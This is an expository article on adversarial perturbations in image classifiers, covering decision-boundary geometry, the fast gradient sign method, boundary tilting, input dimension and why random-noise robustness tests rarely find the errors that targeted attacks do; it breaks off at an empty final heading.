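# Adversarial perturbations as directions, and why noise tests miss them

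## Perturbations, decision boundaries and two kinds of robustness test

An adversarial perturbation is a small change made to a machine-learning model's input in order to produce a wrong answer. The best-known cases come from image classification. For example, a program that correctly labels a photograph as a panda may label it as another animal after somebody alters the colour values by amounts too small to see. Random changes of the same size usually do no harm. Both kinds of altered image are equally far from the original, but they differ from it in different directions, and a random direction almost never lines up with a harmful one. A model can therefore make almost no errors in a test with random noise and still fail on nearly every image when somebody searches for a harmful change.

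### An image as a point in space

CIFAR-10 is a widely used collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image is 32 pixels wide and 32 pixels high, and each pixel has three colour values, so an image consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, here on a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (full intensity). These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions, called the input space, and d stands for its number of dimensions. Lengths, angles and straight lines follow the same formulas there as in two or three dimensions. Every possible image of this format, including television static, is a point in the input space.

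A classifier assigns a class to every point of the input space, even to points that no camera would produce. A neural network computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. The classifier thus divides the input space into regions, and the decision boundary is the surface where the assigned class changes.

The simplest case, which Petersen and Zech (2025) work through in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, has two classes and a linear classifier. The classifier multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the products and takes the class from the sign of the sum. Its decision boundary is the flat surface where the sum is zero. The shortest path from an image x to that surface runs along the weight vector w, at right angles to the surface, and its length is |w·x| / ‖w‖, the size of the sum divided by the length of w. A neural network's boundary bends,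 so no such formula holds exactly, but each input still has a worst-case distance r, the length of the shortest perturbation that changes the model's answer.

A perturbation is a list of 3,072 numbers, each of which the tester adds to the corresponding number in the image. It has a size and a direction. Doubling every number in the perturbation doubles its size but doesn't change its direction.

In the definition that Petersen and Zech use, a perturbation that changes the classifier's answer is adversarial only if it meets three conditions. The altered image must lie within a set distance of the original, it must still belong to the same class by a ground truth that stands for human judgement, and the classifier must be right on the original and wrong on the altered version. Without the second condition, repainting a cat as a dog would count as an attack. Testers rarely check that condition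 image by image. Instead, they keep the permitted change so small that the true class is very unlikely to have changed.

Engineers train a network using a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. They compute how the loss varies with the network's weights and use the result to adjust the weights. The same calculation can also show how the loss varies with the input. This gives the loss gradient, a list of 3,072 rates of change, one for each colour value. For a small enough perturbation, the change in the loss is close to the dot product of the perturbation and the gradient (the sum of the products of their matching entries). A step along the gradient raises the loss faster than any other step of the same length, and a step at right angles to it leaves the loss unchanged to first order. The gradient describes the loss only in the immediate neighbourhood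 of the image, and the loss may behave differently further out.

### Measuring size, and the length of noise

Two measures of perturbation size are common in this field. The L2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The L∞ norm, or max norm, is the largest entry, ignoring sign. The two norms can rank the same perturbations in opposite order. Changing one colour value of the small image from 0 to 1 gives a perturbation whose norms both equal 1. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255, which is eight steps of an ordinary 8-bit image, gives an L∞ norm of only 0.031 but an L2 norm of 1.74. A robustness test therefore needs a stated norm as well as a budget ε, the largest perturbation size it allows.

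The usual random perturbation is Gaussian noise, in which each of the d numbers is drawn independently from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Each squared entry averages σ², so the squared length of the resulting vector averages dσ², which suggests a length of about σ√d. This estimate is useful because the length varies little from draw to draw. For σ = 1, Wegner (2021), in *Lecture Notes on High-Dimensional Data*, proves that the average length differs from √d by at most 1/√d and that the variance of the length is at most 2 for every d. In his simulation, a hundred random vectors in 10,000 dimensions had an average length of 100.03, with a variance of 0.52. A textbook, *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026), gives tighter limits on the average, d/√(d+1) from below and √d from above. For d = 3,072, these are 55.417 and 55.426.

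Noise with σ = 0.1 on the small image has a length of about 5.54, and a typical draw is within 0.14 of that. Clipping values below 0 or above 1 shortens it somewhat. Noise of a given σ therefore has a practically fixed length and a random direction. If σ is set so that the noise is as long as an adversarial perturbation, any difference in the damage must come from direction.

But the comparison depends on the norm. Noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε for each colour value has an L2 length of about ε√(d/3), or 32ε for the small image. An attacker who moves every value by the full ε stays within the same L∞ limit but produces a perturbation with an L2 length of 55ε.

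### The discovery of 2013 and the picture of pockets

Researchers expected image classifiers to be stable under tiny changes, since a tiny change cannot turn one object into another. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that this expectation was wrong, and they called the tiny changes that alter the classification "non-random". For an image x and a chosen wrong class, they looked for the shortest vector r such that the network assigns x + r to that class, with all pixel values still between 0 and 1. They could not solve this problem exactly for a neural network, so they used a standard optimisation routine to lower a weighted sum of the size of r and the network's loss for the wrong class. An outer search adjusted the weight. Because the solutions are approximate, the lengths they report are upper limits on the true worst-case distance.

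The search succeeded on every sample they tried. For AlexNet, then a leading network for photographs, they showed altered pictures that look unchanged, all of which the network labelled "ostrich". The root-mean-square change per pixel value averaged 0.0065 over 64 examples, less than two intensity steps in an 8-bit image.

They compared adversarial perturbations with Gaussian noise on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. They measured distortion as the L2 length divided by √784, which for Gaussian noise equals σ. Three small networks misclassified 2.0 to 2.1% of unaltered test digits. Adversarial perturbations with an average distortion of about 0.06 raised the error to 100%, while Gaussian noise of the same length (σ = 0.06) raised it to between 2.2 and 2.6%. Even with σ = 1, which left the digits hardly readable, 51% of the answers were correct.

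Szegedy and colleagues offered a possible explanation for why a network that does so well on fresh test images fails so close to each of them. They described the errors as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image will hardly ever hit, and compared them to the rational numbers. There is a fraction between any two real numbers, yet a real number drawn at random is almost surely not a fraction. Errors might likewise be everywhere but almost never turn up in random samples. Szegedy and colleagues added that they had no deep understanding of how often such errors occur.

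The comparison between adversarial examples and fractions on the number line cannot be literally true. Petersen and Zech prove that if a classifier's score changes by at most C per unit of distance, and an image has a score of size s on the correct side, then no adversarial example lies closer to it than s/C. Every such image therefore has a ball around it that contains no errors, though the ball may be small, whereas every interval of the number line contains fractions. A looser version of the comparison could still be true, with errors in many small, separate regions just outside the ball.

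Szegedy soon co-wrote a paper that rejected this version too. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) moved an image of a digit step by step along a line set by the signs of the loss gradient and recorded the network's scores. Once the wrong answers began, they continued over a wide stretch of the line. The paper concluded that direction matters more than the exact point, because many tiny changes in one direction add up. The plot covers only one image and one network, so the conclusion depends mostly on that explanation.

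A noise test cannot show whether adversarial errors lie in pockets or in a broad region, because random noise would seldom cause an error in either case. Moving the input further along a harmful direction should distinguish the two, since the model should soon give the correct answer again if the errors lie in pockets but keep making errors if they fill a broad region.

### How often, or whether at all

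In a noise test, the tester adds randomly drawn perturbations and counts the model's errors. In an attack-based test, the tester searches for a harmful perturbation within a budget. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that scores models on both kinds of robustness, defines them as separate quantities. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that the answer stays correct when the perturbation is drawn from a stated random distribution. A model is adversarially robust if no perturbation within the budget makes the answer wrong, and testers look for such a perturbation by maximising the loss.

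Suppose that one in a billion of the allowed changes to an image causes an error. A tester who draws even a million of them at random will most likely find no errors, but harmful changes still exist, and an attacker needs only one.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, make the same distinction between average-case and worst-case performance, and they give good reasons to care about the average. Their benchmark has fifteen corruptions, including fog, motion blur and Gaussian noise, which appears in photographs taken in poor light. A noise test is the right tool for a manufacturer who wants to know how often a camera system fails at dusk.

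The tests also differ in what they require and what their results prove. A noise test requires only the model's outputs, while attacks often rely on access to its gradients, as *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) notes. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, because the tester can show the altered image. A failed attack is much weaker evidence of robustness, because the search may have been poor. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) stresses that it means only that nobody has found an adversarial example yet.

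Zhang and colleagues report results for a network with ordinary training on CIFAR-10, whose images each consist of 3,072 numbers. The network classified 94.85% of unaltered images correctly. On those images, it kept the correct answer 97.64% of the time under uniform noise of radius 0.03. Under the benchmark's strongest attacks, its accuracy was 0%. When they trained the same kind of network on noisy images, the noise score rose to 99.12%, but accuracy under the strongest attacks stayed at 0%. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) also describes earlier work in which training with random perturbations improved the noise result but left worst-case robustness near zero. A model can therefore do well on a noise test and fail an attack test, though the 2013 MNIST figures are better evidence for comparing noise and attacks of equal length.

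### Three claims about direction

The statement that adversarial perturbations are "directions" can mean that a single input has harmful directions, that different inputs share them, or that different models share them. Writers often switch between these claims without saying so, but each needs its own evidence.

Researchers can show that one input has a harmful direction by finding a perturbation that fools the model on that input and then varying the perturbation's length, as Goodfellow and colleagues did with an image of a digit. If the errors persist along the line, "direction" is a fair description, but the result doesn't establish anything about other images.

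Testing whether different inputs share adversarial directions requires a different experiment: compute a perturbation, add it to many images, and count the errors. A linear classifier is certain to show sharing because its boundary is flat, so the shortest path across it runs along the same line for every image, in opposite directions for the two classes. In a neural network, the loss gradient varies from image to image, so each image could have its own harmful directions that don't cause errors on other images. Goodfellow and colleagues infer that directions are shared from the importance of direction, which is sound for a linear model but only a conjecture for a deep one.

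The formulas contain the same slip. Hendrycks and Dietterich define adversarial robustness as the lowest accuracy over all inputs that any single small perturbation can produce. Taken literally, this definition describes a search for a universal perturbation, one vector that fools the model on most inputs. The usual attack-based test lets the attacker choose a new perturbation for each image, which is much easier.

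A perturbation transfers if it was made for one model and also fools another. To test for transfer, Szegedy and colleagues (2013) split the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves and trained networks on each. Perturbations made for a network from one half caused errors of 5.1 to 8.2% in networks from the other half, compared with 2.2 to 2.6% for noise of the same length. When they lengthened the perturbations to a distortion of 0.1, the errors rose to between 22 and 50%, while noise of that length still caused less than 3%. In all these trials each image kept its own perturbation and only the network changed, so the result is evidence that perturbations transfer between models, but not that one perturbation works on many images. Similarly, a vector that fools one network on most images might not fool another network at all.

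## How many small changes in one direction add up

Szegedy and colleagues found their adversarial perturbations by numerical search and could not firmly explain why such short ones existed. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed an explanation that isn't specific to deep networks. They argued that even a linear classifier is vulnerable to such perturbations if its score is a sum of enough terms.

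### The arithmetic of a linear score

Most digital images store each colour value in eight bits, which discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the full range. A classifier should give the same answer for two images that differ by less than that in every value. A linear classifier, however, adds up all the differences. If w is its list of weights, x the original image and η the perturbation, the score of the altered image is w·x + w·η. The perturbation shifts the score by the same amount, w·η, for every image.

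Suppose an attacker can change each of n inputs by at most ε. The attacker chooses each entry of η separately, so the best choice is +ε where the weight is positive and −ε where it is negative, or η = ε·sign(w). Every product in the sum is then positive, and if the weights have an average magnitude of m, the score rises by εmn.

Now suppose a coin toss decides each sign and all the weights have magnitude m. Each product is +εm or −εm with equal probability, so most of them cancel. The variance of each product is ε²m², and because the products are independent, the variance of their sum is nε²m². The typical shift is the square root of that, εm√n.

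For the small colour images of CIFAR-10, n is 3,072. With ε = 8/255 and every weight of magnitude 0.01, changing a single colour value can move the score by only 0.0003. Changing all of them moves the score by 0.96 if the changes follow the signs of the weights, but typically by about 0.017 if the signs are random, 55 times less. Both perturbations change every colour value by exactly 8/255, so they have the same size in either norm and differ only in direction.

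### The fast gradient sign method

A neural network has no single weight vector. Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that ordinary networks are still close to linear over short distances, because engineers build them from parts that are easy to train, and those parts are mostly linear. The commonest one, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. If a network is nearly linear around an image, the loss gradient can take the place of the weights. The resulting attack, the fast gradient sign method, has five steps:

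1. Run the image through the network and compute the loss for the correct class.
2. Work backwards through the network to get the loss gradient.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry.
4. Multiply the signs by ε.
5. Add the result to the image and classify it again.

If a model has three inputs and the gradient of its loss is (0.3, −0.001, 0.02), the perturbation for ε = 0.03 is (0.03, −0.03, 0.03). The predicted rise in the loss is 0.03 × (0.3 + 0.001 + 0.02), or about 0.0096. The second input changes as much as the first, although its gradient is 300 times smaller. This is because the max norm limits each input separately, so changing one input less wouldn't allow a larger change to another. Under a limit on L2 length, the attacker would move along the gradient itself, which would mostly change the first input.

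This method finds the most damaging perturbation within the max-norm limit for a linear classifier, but for a network it relies on the gradient at the original image still holding at the end of the step. Attacks that take many smaller steps and recompute the gradient each time are usually stronger. The one-step version takes very little compute, which made it practical in 2014 to attack thousands of images during training.

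The first results were on MNIST digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25. Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression, a linear classifier that turns its score into a probability, to tell 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on unaltered digits to 99% on attacked ones. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On preprocessed CIFAR-10 images attacked with ε = 0.1, a convolutional maxout network, which applies the same weights at every position in the image, had an error rate of 87.15%.

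The maxout results support the idea that networks are nearly linear, since an attack derived for linear models worked on maxout networks. They don't show that the method finds the smallest harmful perturbation. A change of 0.25 in every pixel is easy to see, although people can still read the digits. Szegedy and colleagues had fooled their own MNIST networks with much smaller changes.

### Training on noise as a control

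If small changes cause errors, an obvious remedy is to train the network on many slightly changed images with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this with two kinds of random noise, one that added either +ε or −ε to each pixel and one that added a value drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. They compared both with adversarial training, which gives equal weight in the training loss to unaltered images and images attacked with the fast gradient sign method. They kept recomputing these attacks as the network changed.

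| Training of the maxout network | Error on attacked digits | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Random +ε or −ε | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Uniform noise | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| Adversarial | 17.9% | 81.4% |

The second row is the most informative control. Random signs produce perturbations of the same size as the attack's, in either norm, so the noise-trained network was trained on changes of the right size in the wrong directions, and it improved by about three percentage points. The comparison with adversarial training is less controlled, because Goodfellow and colleagues had also enlarged the network for that experiment, from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. They also measured the 17.9% with the same one-step attack they had used in training, so a better search might have found more errors.

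"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" attributes the failure of noise training to the noise having an average dot product of zero with any fixed direction g, such as the loss gradient at one image. If each entry ηᵢ of the noise averages zero, so does each term gᵢηᵢ of the dot product, and so does their sum. To first order, random noise therefore lowers the loss about as often as it raises it, and many of the noisy images are no harder for the network than the originals.

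Random-sign noise is weak when a model has many inputs because its dot product with the gradient, a sum over all the inputs, rarely strays far from its average of zero. With a single input the average is also zero, but the noise is the worst possible change half the time. On a digit with 784 pixels and gradient entries of equal magnitude, the noise typically has 1/28 of the attack's effect on the loss. Training on such noise almost never gives the network an example that resembles an attack.

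### Direction and position

The same arithmetic supports the claim that direction matters more than position. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, a perturbation needs only a positive dot product with the loss gradient and a large enough size. In a linear classifier, if the boundary is at distance r from an image, a straight path at an angle φ to the shortest one reaches it after a distance of r/cos φ, or 2r at 60°. The classifier assigns everything beyond the boundary to the other class, so going too far still produces a wrong answer. The starting image affects only how far the attacker has to go.

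This claim depends heavily on the words "large enough". A direction almost at right angles to the gradient has a positive dot product with it half the time, but the distance to the boundary in that direction may be far greater than any reasonable perturbation budget allows.

For networks, the evidence comes from a plot of a single digit moved along the sign direction. The scores of the ten classes, before conversion to probabilities, changed along nearly straight segments. Radial basis function networks, by contrast, respond strongly only near stored points, so they are far from linear. A shallow one misclassified 55.4% of attacked digits, but its average confidence in those errors was only 1.2%.

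Even so, linear parts don't necessarily make a network vulnerable. The adversarially trained maxout network had the same kind of units and resisted most one-step attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that a network with a hidden layer can learn to keep its score constant around each training image while still giving different images different scores, which a linear classifier cannot do.

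### The objection that high dimension is not enough

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, accept the formula εmn but reject the conclusion drawn from it. The original score w·x is also a sum of n terms. If the typical weights and pixel values stay the same as n grows, they argue, the score also grows in proportion to n, so the attack's effect stays just as small relative to the score.

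Suppose a grey image has 3,072 values, all 0.5. If every weight is +0.01, the score is 15.4, and an attack that shifts it by 0.96 can't reverse its sign. If each weight is instead randomly +0.01 or −0.01, the score is typically about 0.28 in size, and the same shift easily reverses its sign. The number of inputs and the strength of the attack are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on how well the weights line up with the image.

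Tanay and Griffin tested their argument on images of 3s and 7s, both at 28 × 28 pixels and enlarged to 200 × 200. They trained a linear support vector machine, which fits a boundary with a wide margin, on each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Getting 99% of the test digits misclassified took a perturbation with an L2 length of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. Both are a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel, so the fiftyfold increase in dimension did not make the digits easier to attack.

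They also built an image classification problem with 10,000 inputs and no adversarial examples. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear support vector machine learned weights near zero on the left and nearly equal weights on the right. Moving an image by the shortest path to the classifier's boundary turns its right half grey, and moving it further in the same direction turns a black half white, which really changes the image's class. A linear classifier can therefore have many inputs without being vulnerable to adversarial examples.

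Tanay and Griffin explain adversarial examples by how close the boundary lies to the data. Real images fill only a small part of the input space, and a boundary can separate the classes within that part while tilting so that it runs nearly parallel to it outside. They measure this tilt by the angle between the classifier's weight vector and the line joining the two classes' average images, or centroids.

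Tilting a classifier's boundary towards a direction in which the data vary little can leave its accuracy almost unchanged. In one calculation, the standard deviation of the data is a thousand times smaller along one direction than along another. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° towards the direction of low variation changes the classification of only 0.2% of the data. But the average distance to the boundary is proportional to the cosine of the angle, so it shrinks to about a sixth.

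### An example with two inputs

*A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (Tanay and Griffin, 2018) explains the idea with images made of only two numbers. A numerical version of such an example can separate the effect of tilt from that of dimension.

Each image consists of two numbers, a and b. In class I, a lies between −1.5 and −0.5, and in class J it lies between 0.5 and 1.5. In both classes b is always 0, so the centroids are (−1, 0) and (1, 0). A straight boundary through the origin with tilt θ has weights (cos θ, sin θ). Because b is 0, the score of an image is a·cos θ, which has the correct sign for every θ below 90°, so all these classifiers label the data perfectly.

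Boundaries with different tilts are not equally robust, because the distance from a centroid to the boundary is cos θ, where θ is the tilt. With no tilt, the distance is 1, and the shortest path leads straight towards the other class. With a tilt of 85°, the distance is 0.087, and the path runs almost entirely along b, which has nothing to do with the class. Anyone who knows that only a determines the class would say that the altered image still belongs to its original class.

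A single odd training example can cause such a tilt. If the training set includes the point (−1, 0.1) labelled J, right beside the centre of class I, a line must tilt by at least about 79° to classify every training point correctly, or by more than 84° if it passes through the origin. L2 regularisation, a training penalty on large weights, makes such a tilt less likely. With a weak penalty, training concentrates on the misclassified points, while a strong penalty makes it push both classes as a whole away from the boundary and leave the odd point misclassified.

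A boundary can therefore be close to the data with only two inputs, and the half-noise images show that it need not be close with 10,000. Despite this objection, the rule for the attack still holds with two inputs: the most damaging max-norm perturbation follows the signs of the weights and shifts the score by ε times the sum of their magnitudes. But the rule doesn't determine how far the original image is from the boundary.

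Dimension does explain why noise tests miss the weakness. In two dimensions, a perturbation of length 0.2 in a random direction from the centroid of class I crosses the boundary tilted at 85° in about 36% of draws, so a noise test would expose this classifier at once. With thousands of inputs, a random direction has almost no component along the weights, so the test misses the boundary even though it is just as close.

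It is less certain how far tilting explains real failures. On 3s and 7s, the angle grew from about 4° to 83° as Tanay and Griffin weakened the regularisation, and test error was lowest at an intermediate setting. They suspected that deep networks suffer from a nonlinear version of the same overfitting. In 2018 they found that a strong penalty on the weights of a small convolutional network reduced its test error on MNIST from 1.6% to 1.2% and made attacks on it require larger perturbations. But they reported that the penalty seemed to help less as models became more nonlinear.

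### Image size in trained networks

The attack's shift grows as √n rather than n once we account for how engineers set the weights. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) point out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that engineers start training with random weights whose typical size shrinks as 1/√n, which keeps the signals inside the network on the same scale. In the earlier example, four times as many inputs would come with weights of 0.005 instead of 0.01. The attack's shift would then double, from 0.96 to 1.93, while the shift from random signs would stay at 0.017.

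Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove this growth for a wide class of ReLU networks before training. To test whether it persists after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to up to 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and trained networks with the same number of parameters on each size. The loss gradient, measured by the sum of its entries' magnitudes, still grew with the square root of the number of inputs, and the networks became easier to attack. Accuracy on unperturbed images didn't depend on size. Adversarial training weakened the trend and, when strong enough, removed it, but by then accuracy had begun to fall.

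These networks behaved differently from Tanay and Griffin's support vector machines, even though both experiments used enlarged images with no new content. Extra inputs can therefore make a model more vulnerable, depending on how it is trained.

Enlarged images are artificial, so Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, instead shrank high-resolution images to between 64 and 400 pixels a side. They attacked 192 networks, some with defences, on three image collections. For the most robust network at each size, they measured the mean squared change per value that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images. From the smallest size to the largest, this change fell by a factor of about 6 for photographs of food and more than 20 for AI-generated pictures that the network had to sort by generator.

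The number of inputs rose by a factor of 39. The measured factors lie between 1, the value if size made no difference, as with the enlarged digits, and 39, the value under exact square-root growth. Larger pictures also contain finer detail, so the networks may have relied on different cues at different sizes.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also examined theorems stating that adversarial examples are inevitable in high dimensions. These theorems assume that each class is spread widely over the input space, but the researchers estimated that real classes occupy a tiny share of it, and that this share shrinks as resolution increases. With these values, one of the best-known theorems gives a minimum probability below zero, which is uninformative. The researchers leave open whether the measured trend comes from the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

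### Random convolutional networks

A linear classifier with random Gaussian weights typically gives an image x a score of magnitude about ‖x‖, the length of the image. If the image has n values, the weight vector has length about √n, so the typical distance to the decision boundary is about ‖x‖/√n. For an image with 3,072 values, that is about 1/55 of the image's length. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) proves that one gradient step of roughly this length reverses the answer of an untrained two-layer network with random weights.

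Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, are harder to analyse because their repeated weights are not independent. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, proved that random convolutional networks also have adversarial examples. The result includes ReLU networks of any fixed depth, with no limit on layer width. His proof does not show how to find the examples, and the distance it guarantees is not always the shortest possible.

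In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) consider a network that separates two classes by the sign of its output, and an input whose values are no larger than 1. With a probability of at least 0.95 over the random weights, a single gradient step reverses the sign. The step is shorter than a constant that doesn't depend on n, the number of input values. If most input values are well away from zero, the length of the step is of the order of ‖x‖/√n, as in the linear case.

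The proof establishes the near-linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues had only supposed. With high probability, the output is no larger than some number A, and the gradient has at least some length C. Within a distance of 2A/C from the input, the gradient changes by at most C/3, so its length stays at least 2C/3. Following the gradient downhill for that distance therefore lowers a positive output by at least 4A/3, which is more than A, so the output changes sign. A further argument shows that one straight step is enough.

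"Most" in the title refers to networks with random weights, and the theorem also assumes a fixed number of layers. The number of channels (values stored at each position) must not grow too much from one layer to the next and must be at least a constant times the logarithm of the number of positions. Standard image classifiers probably do not meet these conditions, since a colour photograph has three channels and ordinary networks often expand them to dozens in the first layer. The activation function must also be smooth, which excludes ReLU, although Daniely and Mehalel expect the result to extend to it.

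A network with random weights hasn't been fitted to any data, so overfitting cannot be the only source of nearby boundaries. This is compatible with the tilting view. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random weight vector is almost certainly close to perpendicular to the line between two class centroids, so a random linear classifier starts out with a strong tilt that training would have to remove. The theorem doesn't cover trained networks, but in the experiments of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, the square-root growth persisted after ordinary training.

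## Why random noise of the same size rarely crosses the boundary

The nearest decision boundary can be very close to an image, yet random noise ten times longer than that distance will almost never push the image across it, because the noise moves the image almost entirely parallel to the boundary. For a flat boundary, a short calculation gives the chance of a crossing.

### Random directions are almost perpendicular to a fixed one

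Let u be a fixed direction, such as that of the shortest path from an image to the boundary, and let v be a random direction, both vectors of length 1. Their dot product u·v is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. If we rotate the axes so that u lies along the first one, u·v is the first coordinate of v. The squares of the d coordinates of v add up to 1, and v is equally likely to point in any direction, so each square averages 1/d. The dot product is therefore typically about 1/√d in size.

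In two dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and u has a typical size of 0.71, which corresponds to 45°. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers, it is 0.018, so a typical random direction is within about 1° of a right angle to u. ImageNet photographs usually enter a network as 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers, and the typical deviation from a right angle is then only 0.15°.

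In 3,072 dimensions, the dot product of u and a random unit vector exceeds 0.1 in size in about three of every hundred million draws. A dot product that large means the vector lies within about 84° of the line through u. This is rare because a random vector spreads its length over all 3,072 axes, and all but one of them are perpendicular to u.

### The chance of crossing a flat boundary

The flat-boundary model replaces the decision boundary near an image with a flat surface at the worst-case distance r. Noise of length ρ in direction v moves the image towards this surface by ρ(u·v), so it crosses if u·v is greater than r/ρ. When d is large, u·v follows very nearly a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d. The probability of a crossing is therefore about

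Q(r√d / ρ),

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the movement towards the boundary is itself normal with standard deviation σ, so the probability is exactly Q(r/σ). The two expressions agree because such noise has a length of about σ√d.

Noise of length r, the same size as the shortest harmful perturbation, would have to point exactly along u to reach the boundary, which has probability zero. Longer noise has these chances:

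| Inputs (d) | Noise length | r√d / ρ | Chance of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,528 | 10r | 38.8 | about 10⁻³²⁹ |
| 150,528 | 100r | 3.88 | 1 in 19,000 |
| 150,528 | 388r | 1.00 | 16% |
| 3,072 | 10r | 5.54 | 1 in 67 million |
| 3,072 | 20r | 2.77 | 1 in 360 |
| 3,072 | 55r | 1.01 | 16% |

The noise crosses the boundary often only when its length approaches r√d, because at that length it typically moves the input about r towards or away from the boundary. Even much longer noise crosses at most half the time in this model, since half of all directions lead away from the boundary.

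Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) found in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* that adversarial perturbations of L2 length 0.1 cut the accuracy of an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 classifier from 95% to 51%. For an image with r = 0.1, noise with σ = 0.01, about 2.5 steps of an 8-bit image, has a length of 0.55, more than five times r. Its chance of crossing a flat boundary is Q(10), or about 8 × 10⁻²⁴. With σ = 0.1, the chance is Q(1), or 16%.

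Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove an upper bound that doesn't rely on the normal approximation. If the noise is drawn uniformly from a ball of radius ρ around the image, the probability of crossing is at most ½(1 − r²/ρ²)^(d/2). For ρ = 10r and d = 3,072, this is about one in ten million, roughly seven times the value in the table. For a fixed ratio of ρ to r, the bound falls exponentially with d.

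When the length of the noise is fixed, the probability of crossing the boundary falls as the number of inputs, d, grows. Testers usually fix σ instead, and the crossing probability, Q(r/σ), then doesn't depend on d. Noise with a fixed σ gets longer as d grows, which exactly offsets its worse alignment with the direction to the boundary.

### Searching inside a random subspace

A noise test tries one random direction at a time. An attacker could instead draw m random directions and search all their combinations, which form an m-dimensional subspace. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, call this semi-random noise, because chance selects the subspace and a search selects the perturbation inside it. They prove that for a linear classifier, the shortest harmful perturbation in the subspace has a length of about

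r√(d/m).

The length is r when m = d, since the attacker can search the whole space, but when m = 1 the attacker can only move along one random line, and the length is on the order of r√d, as the crossing formula also suggests.

For two classes, the proof compares the shortest path to the boundary in the whole space with the shortest path inside the subspace. If the image has score s and the classifier has weights w, the first path has length |s|/‖w‖. A perturbation inside the subspace changes the score only through w_S, the projection of w onto the subspace, so the second path has length |s|/‖w_S‖. The second path is therefore longer by a factor of ‖w‖/‖w_S‖.

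To find that factor, Fawzi and colleagues use the fact that projecting a fixed vector onto a random m-dimensional subspace is equivalent to projecting a random vector onto a fixed one. The share of the vector's squared length that lies in the subspace therefore has the same distribution as the sum of the first m squared coordinates of a random unit vector. Each squared coordinate averages 1/d, so the sum averages m/d, and the path to the boundary is longer by a factor of about √(d/m). With more than two classes, the proof applies the same argument to the boundary with each wrong class and adds up the probabilities that each share deviates from its average.

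The result becomes more precise as m grows, because the random fluctuations of m squares partly cancel. With 250 directions, the typical deviation is under 5%. The median distance to a flat boundary along a single random line is 1.5r√d, but one line in twenty reaches the boundary within about 0.5r√d, and one in twenty needs more than 16r√d.

### How much the boundary may bend

For a nonlinear classifier, Fawzi and colleagues assume that the boundary is smooth and limit its curvature. The limit is strict because a path inside a small subspace runs almost parallel to the boundary. Such a path meets a flat boundary about r√(d/m) to the side of the nearest boundary point, where r is the distance from the input to that point, d is the input dimension and m is the subspace dimension. At a sideways distance s, a surface that curves like a sphere of radius R departs from its tangent plane by about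 s²/(2R). The departure here is therefore about r²d/(2mR), and the flat-boundary estimate holds only if this is small compared with r.

The theorem requires R to be at least 5rd/m, times a factor close to 1 when m is large, which keeps the departure to about a tenth of r. With high probability, the shortest harmful perturbation in the subspace is then between about 0.875 and 1.45 times r√(d/m) long, up to factors close to 1. To define R, Fawzi and colleagues take, at each point on the boundary, the largest ball on each side that touches the boundary there without crossing it. R is the smallest radius among all these balls. They apply the condition separately to each pair of classes, so the sharp corners where three classes meet don't violate it. They also leave out classes whose boundaries are too far away to matter.

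For a subspace with 1% of the dimensions, R must be at least 500r. For a single random direction in a 150,528-dimensional space, it must be more than 750,000r. Fawzi and colleagues did not check this condition for real networks, because the curvature is hard to estimate in so many dimensions. They relied on two-dimensional pictures in which the boundaries look nearly flat. In one of these settings, the curvature of the drawn lines would satisfy the condition for subspaces with a thousandth of the dimensions.

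### The test on trained networks

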